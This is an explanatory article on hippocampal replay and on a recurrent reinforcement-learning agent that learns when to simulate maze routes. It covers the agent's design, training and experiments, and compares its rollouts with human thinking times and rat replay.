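# Recurrent network models that reproduce hippocampal replay and use rollouts to plan

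## Replay, planning and recurrent agents: the background

Hippocampal replay is a brief burst of activity in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the mammalian brain that supports memory for places and events. During a replay, neurons that normally signal an animal's location fire in the order of a path through space, mostly while the animal is still. Some neuroscientists think that a rat uses replay to plan, running through a possible route before it sets off. Others think that replay stores or reorganises memories. In the 2020s, researchers gained a new kind of evidence from artificial neural networks that learn to navigate mazes and, in doing so, produce activity resembling replay. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes the best known of these networks, which can pause and simulate a route before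 it moves.

### Reading a position from place cells

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so the cells active at any moment together indicate where the animal is. The fields form a map specific to the environment. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) describe in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* how the cells quickly change their firing rates and the positions of their fields in an unfamiliar enclosure, forming a new map.

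Researchers can run the inference backwards, from spikes to position, with a decoder. They first record while the animal walks about, and work out each cell's average firing rate at each position, $f_i(x)$ for cell $i$ at position $x$. Later they take a short time window of length $\tau$, count the spikes $n_i$ from each of the $N$ cells, and compute how probable each position is given those counts. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used a standard version:

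$$P(x \mid n_1,\dots,n_N)=\frac{U(x)}{\sum_{x'}U(x')},\qquad U(x)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)^{n_i}\Big)\,e^{-\tau\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)}$$

The product is large at positions where the cells that fired usually fire. The exponential accounts for silent cells by lowering the score of positions where the cells as a group usually fire a lot. The formula treats the cells as independent and all positions as equally likely beforehand. Suppose cell A fires 10 times a second at the north end of a track and once a second at the south end, and cell B does the reverse. If A fires twice in the window and B doesn't fire, the north end scores 100 times as high as the south end, and the decoder gives the north end a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

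Pfeiffer and Foster estimated a moving rat's position using 250-millisecond windows. For the bursts that occur during rest, they used 20-millisecond windows advanced 5 milliseconds at a time, which allowed successive estimates to trace a path.

The decoder's probabilities always sum to one, so it returns a position for any spikes, including noise. To rule out chance sequences, researchers shuffle the data many times, for instance by assigning each cell's spikes to another cell's place field, and keep only the bursts whose path is more orderly than nearly all the shuffled ones. Place cells tend to fire in rapid volleys, so their spikes are not independent samples, and *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* warns that a shuffle which breaks up this structure can let through too many false positives. The number of replays found therefore always depends partly on the analyst's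 criteria.

### Kinds of replay

Most replays coincide with a sharp-wave ripple, a short high-frequency oscillation in the hippocampus. A typical replay lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers its path about 20 times faster than the animal would, according to Ólafsdóttir and colleagues. Replay got its name because neuroscientists first found it in sleeping rats, where the sequences matched routes the animals had recently run. The name is somewhat inaccurate, because some sequences join separate experiences into a path the animal has never taken, as Pfeiffer (2018) points out in the review *The content of hippocampal “replay”*. Pfeiffer and nearly everyone else still use the term.

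In forward replay, cells fire in the same order as when the animal runs the route, and in reverse replay they fire in the opposite order. Forward replay tends to occur before a run and reverse replay after it. Diba and Buzsáki (2007), in *Forward and reverse hippocampal place-cell sequences during ripples*, recorded from three rats that ran back and forth on a track with water at each end. They found that 841 of 887 significant forward events (95%) came before a run and 395 of 464 reverse events (85%) came after one. One would expect this timing if forward replay prepares the run, though Diba and Buzsáki mentioned planning only as an alternative, in their last sentence.

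Replays also differ in the place they depict. A local replay depicts the animal's present surroundings, usually starting from where it stands, while a remote replay depicts somewhere else. In *Awake replay of remote experiences in the hippocampus*, Karlsson and Frank (2009) let rats run on two W-shaped tracks separated by a high barrier. While the rats were on the second track, 147 of 330 candidate bursts (45%) replayed that track, and 182 of 442 (41%) replayed the first. A path on the other side of a barrier can hardly be a plan for the next few steps, so a good deal of replay cannot be route planning in the simple sense. The argument over planning therefore mainly concerns local forward replay, which starts at the animal's true position and runs ahead of it.

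Pfeiffer and Foster made planning the prominent interpretation of such events. In their experiment, four rats searched for chocolate milk in a two-metre-square arena with 36 identical wells. The milk alternated between a "home" well, which stayed the same within a day but changed each day, and a well the rats could not predict. When a rat paused away from home, its replays ended at the home well more often than anywhere else in the arena, and they matched the path it was about to take better than the path it had just taken. This held even in the first 19 trials of a day, when every trip home had a combination of start and goal that was new that day. Time spent at the home well did not explain the bias, since wells where the rats had spent longer showed no such effect. More recently, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reported that hippocampal sequences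 in the three seconds before departure differ depending on where the animal is about to go.

According to the planning interpretation, replay simulates possible routes and so influences the animal's next choice. Pfeiffer and Foster's data fit this view well, but they are correlations. A rat that has already decided to go home might replay the way home without the replay affecting the decision. The arena also had no internal walls, and Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether replay could find good routes around barriers. They guessed that a replay might strengthen connections between neurons along the path, which the rat could then use while running. That mechanism is closer to very quick learning than to comparing options.

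### Planning in a small maze

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward, has more exact terms for these possibilities. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of eight squares around a solid block. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and there is food in the top-right. It can go up and then right, or right and then up, and each route takes four steps. Today a barrier blocks the upper route one step before the food.

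The agent's *state* is the square it occupies. An *action* is a step in one of the four directions. The *reward* is 1 on reaching the food and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the set of probabilities with which the agent takes each available action in its present state; an agent that has no idea about the barrier might go up half the time and right half the time. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there under its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

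$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s\,\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a limit of four steps, the starting corner has a value of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, for an agent that always goes right and continues to the food. The value is half that for an agent that chooses its direction at the corner by coin toss. Learning means changing the policy to increase this value.

The agent can do so by trial and error alone. It can also have a *world model*, which predicts what state or reward will follow an action. The agent can then perform a *rollout*, a sequence of imagined actions drawn from its own policy and run through its world model. Standing in the corner, the agent draws "right" from its policy, the model supplies the next square, the agent draws another action there, and so on. A rollout of right, right, up, up succeeds because it reaches the food, while up, up,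 right, right fails because it stops at the barrier. The world model determines whether a rollout succeeds, so if it lacks the barrier, the agent will count a blocked route as a success.

How the agent uses the result matters for the dispute about replay. In *decision-time planning*, it uses the world model to improve the choice it is about to make. It runs a few rollouts in the corner, finds that the upper route fails, and goes right. In *background planning*, it uses the model, often at rest, to improve stored values or policies for later use. It might run the same sequence an hour afterwards in its cage, lower the stored value of going up, and turn right without hesitation the next day. An observer who saw only the sequence of squares could not tell the two uses apart. Reviewers have also compared replay with background planning. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world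 decision-making via the hippocampus* draws a direct parallel between hippocampal replay and the offline replay of SR-Dyna, a learning algorithm that revisits previously experienced states between bouts of behaviour.

### Networks that learn without changing their weights

The agents at issue here are recurrent neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, the weights. In a recurrent network some connections form loops, so that, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) explains, the activity can preserve information about past events. At each step the network combines its new input $x_t$ with its own previous activity:

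$$h_t=\phi(x_t,\,h_{t-1})$$

The network computes its policy from its activity at time $t$, called the *hidden state* $h_t$. This state depends on the agent's history, so two agents on the same square can act differently if they arrived with different histories.

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, a slow training process adjusts a network's weights over many tasks, after which the network adapts to a new task through its activity alone. Two groups introduced the recurrent version in 2016. *RL^2* (Duan et al., 2016) described the weights as encoding a fast learning algorithm and the activity as storing that algorithm's current state. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) stressed that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the one that trained the weights. In the corridor maze, one would move the food and the barrier for every new task. A trained network would search on its first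 run and head straight for the food on its second, with its weights unchanged, because its hidden state would now store the food's location.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is going on inside recurrent meta reinforcement learning agents?*, tested this reading in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. They trained a second agent, wiping its hidden state after the first run and then giving it the goal's location. It behaved much like the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent therefore carries over, in effect, a belief about which task it is in from one run to the next.

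Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain works this way. In their theory, the recurrent network is the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in flexible decisions, together with the deeper structures it forms loops with. The slow trainer is dopamine, a chemical whose release reflects the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Dopamine tunes the connections over long experience with related tasks, until the network's activity is itself a learning algorithm. To test this, they trained networks, froze the weights, and gave them new problems. When given two levers that delivered rewards at unknown rates, a network tried both and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms.

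They also reproduced a classic experiment in which a monkey chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hides food, and gets a new pair after six tries. Practised monkeys need only one try to learn which object is right. The trained networks also needed only one, although just 14 of 50 reached top performance, and the published learning curve averages those 14. The simulations were meant to resemble the data qualitatively rather than fit them closely, and they are best read as showing that fast learning *can* emerge in this way.

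Another simulation relevant to replay used the "two-step" task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other, and any reward comes after the second stage. If an unusual transition leads to a reward, an agent that merely repeats rewarded actions will make the same first choice again. An agent that takes the task's structure into account will switch, because the other choice leads to the rewarded stage more often. Wang and colleagues' network switched, though it had no rollouts and was trained without a world model, so behaviour that looks like planning is poor evidence that an agent is simulating routes.

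Such a network updates its hidden state once for each input and then outputs an action, whether the problem is trivial or hard. As Jensen and colleagues point out, its thinking time is therefore zero in every situation, whereas people in a maze pause for longer at some points than at others. A modeller could add a rule that converts the network's uncertainty into a delay, but the delay would not improve the choice. For a pause to be useful, the network must be able to carry out further computation during it and control when it happens.

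### The question

Researchers can compare a network that has the option of running rollouts with a rat, to ask whether replay serves the same purpose in the animal as rollouts do in the network. Mattar and Lengyel (2022) reviewed neural and behavioural data in *Planning in the brain*. They found converging evidence that brains represent future states, but judged the data insufficient to settle the details of the planning algorithm.

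The planning interpretation is that replay guides the next choice, as decision-time planning would. Another interpretation is that replay trains later behaviour, which makes it background planning or something close to it. The two can both be true at different moments. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After feedback, people replayed more of the paths they had visited less in the recent past.

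Replay-like activity may also arise in learned networks whether or not they plan. Pfeiffer's review allowed that replay might be a side effect of how hippocampal neurons are wired together. If so, modellers could build a network that closely matches the hippocampus and still not know what replay is for.

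## How a recurrent agent learns when to simulate a route

Jensen and colleagues built a recurrent agent, the Jensen 2024 model, that can spend time on a decision, unlike an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning network. At each moment, the agent can either take a step in a maze or run a rollout, which simulates a route. A rollout uses time in which the agent could have been walking, so the agent has to learn from reward when to run one. The idea of treating simulation as an action comes from machine learning, where Hamrick and colleagues (*Metacontrol for adaptive imagination-based optimization*, 2017) and Pascanu and colleagues (*Learning model-based planning from scratch*, 2017) had built agents that learned whether to imagine or to act.

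### The maze

The maze is a 4 by 4 grid with wrap-around edges, so an agent that walks off the left side reappears on the right, and one that walks off the top reappears at the bottom. Every square therefore has four neighbours, which makes 32 possible passages. To build a maze, Jensen and colleagues start with a wall across every passage. A random walk then removes 15 of these walls, just enough to connect all the squares with a single route between any two. Finally, they remove three more walls at random so that the agent sometimes has a choice of routes.

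Each episode lasts 20 seconds of simulated time and has a new random maze, goal and starting square. The agent can see the walls but not the goal, so it first has to search. When it steps on the goal, it receives a reward of 1 and restarts from a random square. It can then return to the same goal for another reward, and repeat this until time runs out. Each trip from a starting square to the goal is one trial. A step takes 400 milliseconds, so an agent that only walks has 50 steps per episode. To score well, the agent must remember where the goal is after finding it once, and then find short routes to it from anywhere in the maze.

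### The network

The agent is a network of 100 gated recurrent units. Each unit has learned gates that set how much of its previous activity it keeps at each iteration, which makes it easier for the network to retain information such as the goal's location. At each iteration, the network receives the agent's location, its last action, the reward that followed, the positions of all the walls and the time since the episode began.

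The network uses the resulting hidden state $h_k$ to compute a policy over the four steps and a fifth action, "simulate". It also computes a value $V_k$, its estimate of the remaining reward in the episode. Jensen and colleagues don't discount later rewards, because the 20-second limit already penalizes delay.

The world model is a small additional network with 33 units between its input and output. It takes the recurrent network's hidden state and the chosen action, and returns two sets of probabilities over the 16 squares, one for the agent's next location and one for the goal's location. Its next-square predictions were close to perfect early in training, except for the random jumps after a reward. In the biological reading of the model, the recurrent network stands for the prefrontal cortex, the world model for the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, and a rollout for a replay.

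### One rollout

If the agent draws "simulate" from its policy, the following happens:

1. The agent takes the square that its world model rates as the most likely goal. This square serves as the imagined goal for the whole rollout, even if the guess is wrong.
2. It copies its present location and hidden state, so that it can change the copies without moving.
3. It draws one of the four steps from its policy. It cannot draw "simulate" here, so there are no rollouts inside rollouts.
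4. The world model predicts the most likely next square. The program assembles the input that the network would receive on that square, and the network uses it to update the copied hidden state, which yields a new policy.
5. The agent repeats the drawing and predicting until it reaches the imagined goal or has imagined eight actions.

Suppose the agent has found the goal in the top-right corner and then lands in the bottom-left corner. If no walls are in the way, the goal is two steps away, because the agent can leave by the left edge and then by the bottom edge. In the rollout, the agent samples "left", and the world model predicts the bottom-right corner. The agent then samples "down", and the world model predicts the top-right corner, which is the imagined goal. The rollout therefore stops after two actions and counts as successful. If the agent had sampled "right" and "up" and then six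 more actions without reaching the goal, the rollout would have ended unsuccessfully.

The agent then discards both copies. It resumes on the same square, with the hidden state it had before the rollout and two extra inputs. One is the list of imagined actions, and the other is a flag that is 1 if the rollout reached the imagined goal and 0 if it didn't. Each action takes four numbers, one per direction, so the feedback is 32 numbers plus the flag. The network's weights determine how these inputs change the hidden state, and with it the policy. The clock advances 120 milliseconds, however many actions the agent imagined.

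A rollout lets the agent do more computation with the information it already has. It adds no new information about the maze, since the agent's own world model generates every prediction. Before the agent has found the goal, these predictions are partly guesswork, so it may simulate a route to the wrong square.

Jensen and colleagues designed the feedback to return the imagined actions instead of the imagined squares, mainly because a direction takes 4 numbers and a square takes 16. According to the notes in their January 2023 preprint, they also tried returning a learned estimate of value alongside the flag, but dropped it because the agent relied mostly on the flag.

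### Training

The aim of training is to find weights $\theta$ that maximise the expected number of rewards in an episode, averaged over mazes:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\right]$$

$K$ is the number of iterations that fit into 20 seconds. It varies, because rollouts are shorter than steps. The weights change by a policy-gradient rule, which makes an action more likely if more reward followed it than the network had predicted, and less likely if less did. Write $R_k$ for the reward the agent actually collected from iteration $k$ to the end of the episode, and $\delta_k=R_k-V_k$ for the surprise. With the coefficients that Jensen and colleagues used, the update is

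$$\Delta\theta\propto\sum_k\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k(a_k)+0.05\,\nabla_\theta V_k\big)\,\delta_k+0.05\,\nabla_\theta H_k-0.5\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_k\Big]$$

The first term raises or lowers the probability of the action taken, $a_k$, in proportion to the surprise. The second moves the value estimate towards the reward that arrived. $H_k$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. A small reward for entropy keeps the agent exploring. The prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_k$, trains the world model and is large when the model gave a low probability to the true next square or the true goal.

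The rule treats "simulate" like any other action, with no separate term for planning, so the first term applies to it as well. Suppose the network predicts 5 more rewards, runs a rollout, and then collects 6. The surprise is +1, so the update makes "simulate" more likely in similar states. If rollouts near the goal mostly waste time, the surprise there tends to be negative, and over many episodes the agent learns to stop running them there.

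The network also has to learn how to use the feedback, and its weights for those 33 inputs start out arbitrary. They improve because they affect the actions after the rollout, and the rule carries the surprise back to them through the real sequence of hidden states.

Jensen and colleagues treat the rollout as part of the environment, so no gradient passes through it, and the imagined actions enter the learning rule as external inputs. Training therefore never adjusts the policy to make rollouts more informative. The agent imagines the moves it would be inclined to make anyway, and its rollouts improve only because it gets better at choosing physical moves.

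Jensen and colleagues trained five networks, each on 8 million episodes (200,000 batches of 40). They sampled 50,000 wall layouts, counted how often two were identical, and estimated from this that there are about 270 million possible combinations of walls and goal. Each network therefore trained on at most 3% of them, and most of the mazes in later tests were new to it. The weights were frozen after training. During tests, each network took its most probable action instead of drawing one at random, which gave slightly better scores.

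An untrained network chooses a rollout about as often as any other action. Early in training, the networks used rollouts less often than that, then more often, and later somewhat less often again. Jensen and colleagues suggest that rollouts are useless until the network has a working world model and can use the feedback, and that they become less useful again as the policy improves. At the end of training, rollouts made up about 30% of iterations, or roughly 19 rollouts and 44 physical moves per episode, and took up about 11% of the time.

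### When a rollout pays

A rollout takes 120 milliseconds and a step takes 400, so a rollout takes as long as 0.3 steps. It saves time if it shortens the agent's route to the goal by more than 0.3 steps on average.

Take a fork where a wrong turn costs two extra steps, with invented numbers for the rest. Without a rollout the agent turns the right way with probability 0.5, and with one it does so with probability 0.7. The rollout saves

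$$(0.7-0.5)\times 2 = 0.4 \text{ steps}$$

on average, or 160 milliseconds, for a price of 120. The agent comes out 40 milliseconds ahead and should simulate. A second rollout that raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.8 would save only 0.2 steps, or 80 milliseconds, and the agent would do better to start walking. If it were already 90% sure of the turn, even a rollout that removed all doubt would save no more than 0.2 steps. So simulating is worthwhile when the agent is unsure *and* a mistake would be expensive. The trained networks did run more rollouts early in a trial and far from the goal, where there is usually more of the route left to get wrong.

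The agent learns a tendency to simulate in some hidden states and not in others, without first estimating what a rollout will save. This distinguishes it from theories in which an agent must work out a plan before it can tell whether the plan was worth making.

Jensen and colleagues chose to make each rollout take 0.3 times as long as a step so that the networks would use rollouts regularly, and they did so before analysing any human behaviour. They chose episodes of 50 actions to make training easier, then gave people 20 seconds per episode so that they could take about as many steps as the model. Dividing 20 seconds by 50 gives 400 milliseconds per step, so a rollout takes 120 milliseconds, which is similar to the length of a real replay. If each rollout had taken more time, the agent would presumably have simulated less. In the published paper they also examined a version in which each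 imagined action takes 24 milliseconds, so that long rollouts take more time than short ones.

### What rollouts do for the trained agent

To test whether the agent benefits from its rollouts, Jensen and colleagues intervened on the trained networks in several ways. First, they let each network find the goal once in 1,000 mazes, then forced it to run a fixed number of rollouts from its new starting square before it could move. They allowed no further rollouts and counted the steps it took to return to the goal. The count fell with every increase in the number of rollouts, up to at least 15, although the networks seldom ran more than a few in a row unforced. The policy also became less spread out, with more of its probability on fewer moves.

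More rollouts also mean more network updates, which alone could have improved the decision. To check, Jensen and colleagues repeated the test with the feedback set to zero, so that the network went through the same number of updates but received neither the imagined actions nor the flag. The number of steps then fell much less. Because the agent discards its imagined hidden state, the content of a rollout can reach the policy only through the feedback. The smaller drop therefore shows that most of the benefit comes from what the agent imagined.

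Forced rollouts were free in this experiment, in the sense that only steps counted. Whether the agent gains overall depends on the time they take. In the preprint, Jensen and colleagues compared normal episodes with episodes in which they removed "simulate" from the policy, and with a third version in which the agent ran its usual number of rollouts at random moments:

| Condition | Rewards per episode |
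|---|---|
| Rollouts as usual | 7.54 ± 0.03 |
| Same number of rollouts, random timing | 6.75 ± 0.04 |
| No rollouts | 6.54 ± 0.11 |

Without rollouts, the agent has about six more moves per episode but collects one fewer reward. It needs roughly 7.6 moves per reward instead of 5.9, counting the search for the goal. Randomly timed rollouts recover only about a fifth of the lost reward, so most of the benefit depends on simulating at the right moment. This is fairly strong evidence that the networks learned when to simulate, but weaker evidence that an agent needs rollouts to do well here, because a network trained with them may have come to depend on them.

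Another experiment tested how a single rollout changes the next decision. An agent with a good policy is more likely both to have a successful rollout and to take the right step, so the two would be correlated even if the rollout had no effect. To control for this, Jensen and colleagues stopped a network just after it had found the goal and landed on a new square, then drew rollouts from that same hidden state until they had both a successful and an unsuccessful one. If 100 attempts did not produce both, they excluded the episode. They then fed each rollout back to the network separately and compared the probability of taking its first imagined action before and after.

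The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first action if the rollout succeeded and less likely if it failed. Because the maze, the square and the hidden state were all the same, only the rollout can explain the difference. Experimenters can't run this test on a rat, because they can't read out its policy or redraw its replays from the same brain state. The probability of another rollout was also 0.10 higher after a failure than after a success, so the agent was more likely to keep simulating, rather than set off, when it had not yet found a route.

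### A rollout as a learning step

During training, the policy-gradient rule changes the weights to make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. In the trained agent, the weights are fixed, but a rollout has a similar effect by changing the hidden state. Jensen and colleagues propose that this change is approximately a policy-gradient step.

The argument starts from the fact that the policy depends on the hidden state $h$, and so does the reward the agent can expect in the rest of the episode. If $P(\tau)$ is the probability of a sequence of actions $\tau$ under the policy that $h$ produces, and $R_\tau$ is the reward for following that sequence, the expected future reward is

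$$J_{\text{fut}}(h)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,R_\tau$$

To increase it as fast as possible, the hidden state should move along the gradient, which can be rewritten as an average over sequences:

$$\nabla_h J_{\text{fut}}=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,R_\tau\,\nabla_h\log P(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_\tau\,\nabla_h\log P(\tau)\right]$$

One can estimate an average from a single sample. A rollout $\hat\tau$ is such a sample, because the agent draws it from its own policy. This gives the predicted change

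$$\Delta h\propto\left(R_{\hat\tau}-b\right)\nabla_h\log P(\hat\tau)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward that a typical rollout would have achieved. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. If the rollout did better than the baseline, the hidden state moves so as to make that sequence more likely, and if it did worse, the hidden state moves the other way.

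In a toy case, the hidden state is a single number $h$, and the agent turns right at a fork with probability $1/(1+e^{-h})$. At $h=0$ this probability is 0.5, and the gradient of its log is also 0.5. Suppose a successful rollout counts as 1, a failed one counts as 0, and 60% succeed, so $b=0.6$. After a successful rollout to the right, $h$ rises by $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ and the probability of turning right rises to 0.55. After a failed one, $h$ instead falls by 0.3 and the probability falls to 0.43. The agent learns less from a success and more from a failure when success is more common. If 90% of rollouts succeed, a success raises the probability only to 0.51, while a failure lowers it to 0.39.

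Jensen and colleagues trained networks that could simulate up to 4, 8 or 12 actions per rollout. Longer rollouts reach the goal more often, and the networks with longer rollouts tended to react less to success and more to failure.

They also tested the formula directly. This is awkward, because nobody knows what baseline a trained network implicitly uses. Their solution was to ask how the change in hidden state would itself alter if the rollout had been slightly better. Differentiating the formula with respect to $R_{\hat\tau}$ removes $b$, and the theory then predicts that

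$$\alpha^{\text{RNN}}=\frac{\partial\,\Delta h}{\partial R_{\hat\tau}}\qquad\text{points in the same direction as}\qquad \alpha^{\text{PG}}=\nabla_h\log P(\hat\tau)$$

The left-hand quantity comes from the network's actual response to the feedback, and the right-hand one comes from theory. Computing the left-hand quantity requires a number for how good a rollout was. The flag alone is too crude, because a rollout that reaches the goal in two steps is better than one that takes seven. Jensen and colleagues therefore used linear regression to find the combination of feedback inputs that best predicted how soon the agent would get its next reward, and took the strength of that combination as $R_{\hat\tau}$.

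Jensen and colleagues mostly considered the first imagined action. The probabilities of the four possible steps add up to 1, so only three can vary independently, and only three directions in the 100-dimensional space of hidden states matter for that choice. Within those three dimensions, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two quantities, which is 1 if the quantities point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In the preprint, the average cosine was 0.39 ± 0.01. When they altered the feedback to indicate a first action that the agent had not imagined, the average was −0.11 ± 0.004. The feedback also shifted the probabilities of later actions in the rollout. The published version subtracts the average across rollouts before comparing the quantities.

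A cosine of 0.39 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees, so on any one rollout the network follows the gradient only loosely. The match was much closer after averaging over all rollouts that began with the same action. A positive cosine is also not very specific evidence, because any change that makes the first action more likely after a better rollout would produce one, and the experiment with matched rollouts had already shown that the networks make such changes. The effect of rollout length is more distinctive, because it is what one would expect if the networks have something like a baseline. On balance, the evidence supports an approximate version of the theory, in which rollouts move the hidden state in a helpful direction and by a sensible amount.

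The theory would also explain why 15 rollouts are better than five. Each rollout improves the hidden state, so the next one starts from a better policy. Alternatively, the network could remember several imagined routes and pick the best. Jensen and colleagues think the gradual improvement matters more, but did not test whether the networks can also compare remembered routes.

### How much the agent needs to simulate

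In principle, an agent in this maze never needs to simulate a route. Once it has found the goal, it has all the information needed to determine the best route, and a perfect network could output the right step at once. Jensen and colleagues consider two reasons real networks fall short. A network may be too small to compute the right step in one update, or it may not have trained enough to learn how.

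To separate the effects of network size and training, Jensen and colleagues trained five networks at each of three sizes (60, 80 and 100 units) and tested them on 5,000 mazes at regular intervals during training. Smaller networks generally ran more rollouts than larger ones that collected the same reward. At every size, once the networks had learned to use rollouts, they relied on them less as training continued. Limited size and limited training therefore both seem to increase the use of rollouts. Rollouts can't keep increasing as networks get smaller, because a very small network couldn't learn to use the feedback. Jensen and colleagues found substantial use of rollouts between 40 and 140 units and did not train anything larger. They expect that a network with unlimited size and training would not use rollouts.

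Finding out how much a network of 100 units gains from having rollouts available requires training agents without them, not just removing them after training. Ansari, in *Stress-testing rollout-based planning and benchmarking continuous-time foraging with recurrent neural network agents*, rebuilt the model in Python and trained a second set of agents that never had rollouts or a world model. The mazes, the limit of 50 steps and the rollout time of 0.3 steps were unchanged. After 8 million episodes, the agents with and without rollouts both collected about 7.0 rewards per episode.

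So a plain recurrent network can learn to do about as well as one with rollouts on mazes of the kind it trained on, by storing good routes in its weights. This means that when Jensen and colleagues forbade rollouts, their agent lost a whole reward mostly because it had come to depend on them. However, Ansari's agents with rollouts did not reach the 7.54 of the originals. They may have learned to simulate less well, in which case the comparison understates what rollouts can add.

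Ansari tested whether rollouts still help in unfamiliar mazes, where built-in routes are less reliable, by varying how many extra walls the program removed after connecting the squares, from none to 12. Rollouts helped in mazes somewhat like the training ones and hurt performance in very different ones. Agents trained on mazes with no extra openings did better with rollouts when the test mazes had up to about three extra openings, and worse when they had five or more. Agents trained with six extra openings benefited from rollouts when the test mazes had roughly two to nine.

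The likely cause is the world model. For agents trained without extra openings, it predicted the next square almost perfectly in mazes like those they trained in, but only about 70% of the time in the most open ones. About nine in ten of its mistakes in the most open mazes were predictions that the agent would stay where it was, as if blocked by a wall, when it could move. In the more open mazes, the agents also began to lose track of the goal within a few steps of finding it. Their rollouts were therefore testing routes in a simulated maze with walls that did not exist and a goal that might be in the wrong place, and each rollout still used up 0.3 steps.

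## The case that replay is planning: human thinking times and rat recordings

Jensen and colleagues present their agent as a theory of how the brain plans. In this theory, activity in the prefrontal cortex triggers a replay in the hippocampus, which runs through a route the animal might take. The outcome then changes prefrontal activity and the animal's choice, just as a rollout's feedback changes the agent's hidden state and policy.

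This is the strongest form of the planning interpretation, because it gives replay a direct effect on the next choice through a mechanism that could be fast enough to produce it. Most earlier theories of learning from replay relied on dopamine to change the connections between neurons, and it is unclear whether that can happen quickly enough to help with a decision the animal is about to make. In the theory of Jensen and colleagues, replay changes the neurons' activity while their connections stay the same, though they accept that replay may also change connections over longer periods.

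The theory might also explain why experiments disagree. In some, rats tended to take the routes they had replayed. In others they often didn't, and critics have taken this as evidence against planning. Jensen and colleagues argue in their preprint that a planner should follow the good routes it has simulated and avoid the bad ones. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A mismatch between replay and choice counts against planning only if the replayed route was good, so experimenters have to sort replays by whether the route was good before comparing them with behaviour.

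Theta sequences, like replay, may be simulated routes. They are short sweeps of place-cell activity that occur while a rat is running and typically cover the positions just ahead of it. Jensen and colleagues concentrate on replay because it occurs mostly when the animal is still, just as their agent simulates only when it is not moving. They suggest that replay could serve for longer-range planning during pauses, and that theta sequences could update the plan as the animal runs.

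The most direct test would be to record from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex at the same time. Just after a replay, prefrontal activity should shift towards the replayed actions if the route was better than expected, and away from them if it was worse. Jensen and colleagues did not have such recordings, so they relied on less direct evidence from how long people pause in a maze and what rats replay before they set off.

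### Measuring how long people think

Jensen and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, to play the same maze game as the agent. Each person played 40 episodes for a fixed fee of three dollars plus 0.2 cents for every completed trial, so pausing reduced their pay, much as a rollout uses up the agent's time. Jensen and colleagues excluded six people who responded slowly even when they had no route to work out, which left 94. They also discarded each person's first two episodes as practice.

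The time between two key presses includes the time a player takes to see where they are and move a finger, as well as any time spent thinking. To measure the delay from seeing and moving, Jensen and colleagues added 18 guided episodes in which the screen showed the best route. They used the last ten to estimate the distribution of each person's delays, with a separate estimate for the first move of a trial, when the player has just landed on a random square and has to find their position.

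In the ordinary episodes, they treated each response time $t_r$ as the sum of a thinking time and a delay $t_d$. Since thinking time can't be negative, the delay must be shorter than the response. Their estimate of the thinking time is

$$\hat t_{\text{think}} = t_r-\mathbb{E}\left[\,t_d \mid t_d<t_r\,\right]$$

In other words, they subtracted the average of the delays that were shorter than the total time the person took over the move. Suppose a person's delays in the guided episodes were 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds, equally often. If the person takes 700 milliseconds over a move, all three delays are possible and their average is 300, so the estimated thinking time is 400 milliseconds. If the person takes 350 milliseconds, only the two shorter delays are possible and their average is 250, so the estimate is 100 milliseconds.

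The method assigns some thinking time to nearly every move, including moves made without thought, so the differences between situations are more reliable than the absolute values. Jensen and colleagues got similar results with several simpler methods, such as subtracting a constant delay. They define "thinking" as any internal computation that guides the decision, whether or not the person is aware of it.

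Like the agents, people returned to the goal efficiently after finding it once. They thought for longer when they were further from the goal, and longer before the first move of a trial than before later moves. The agents ran more rollouts in the same situations. If each rollout is assumed to take 120 milliseconds, the agents' average thinking time was about 50 milliseconds shorter than people's. Jensen and colleagues suggest this could be because the agents had a better policy or because of the duration assumed for each rollout.

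Another group of 49 people played in mazes that did not wrap around at the edges. The routes were about as long as in the wrap-around mazes, but these players thought for less time and earned more rewards. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people have poorer instincts for a wrap-around world and compensate by thinking more. This fits their theory well, since simulating should be most useful to an agent with a poor policy.

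Players also improved with practice. Between the first five and last five analysed episodes, rewards rose by 7.6% and typical response times fell by 6.8%. The agents similarly ran fewer rollouts late in training. However, part of the human speed-up came from shorter delays in pressing the keys.

### How well the agent predicts a pause

Jensen and colleagues compared people and agents move by move. They put the five trained agents in the mazes each person had played and made the agents take the same steps as that person, though the agents could still run rollouts between steps. Each time an agent reached a new square, the researchers recorded its probability of choosing "simulate". They averaged this probability over 20 runs of each agent and correlated it with the person's thinking time on that square.

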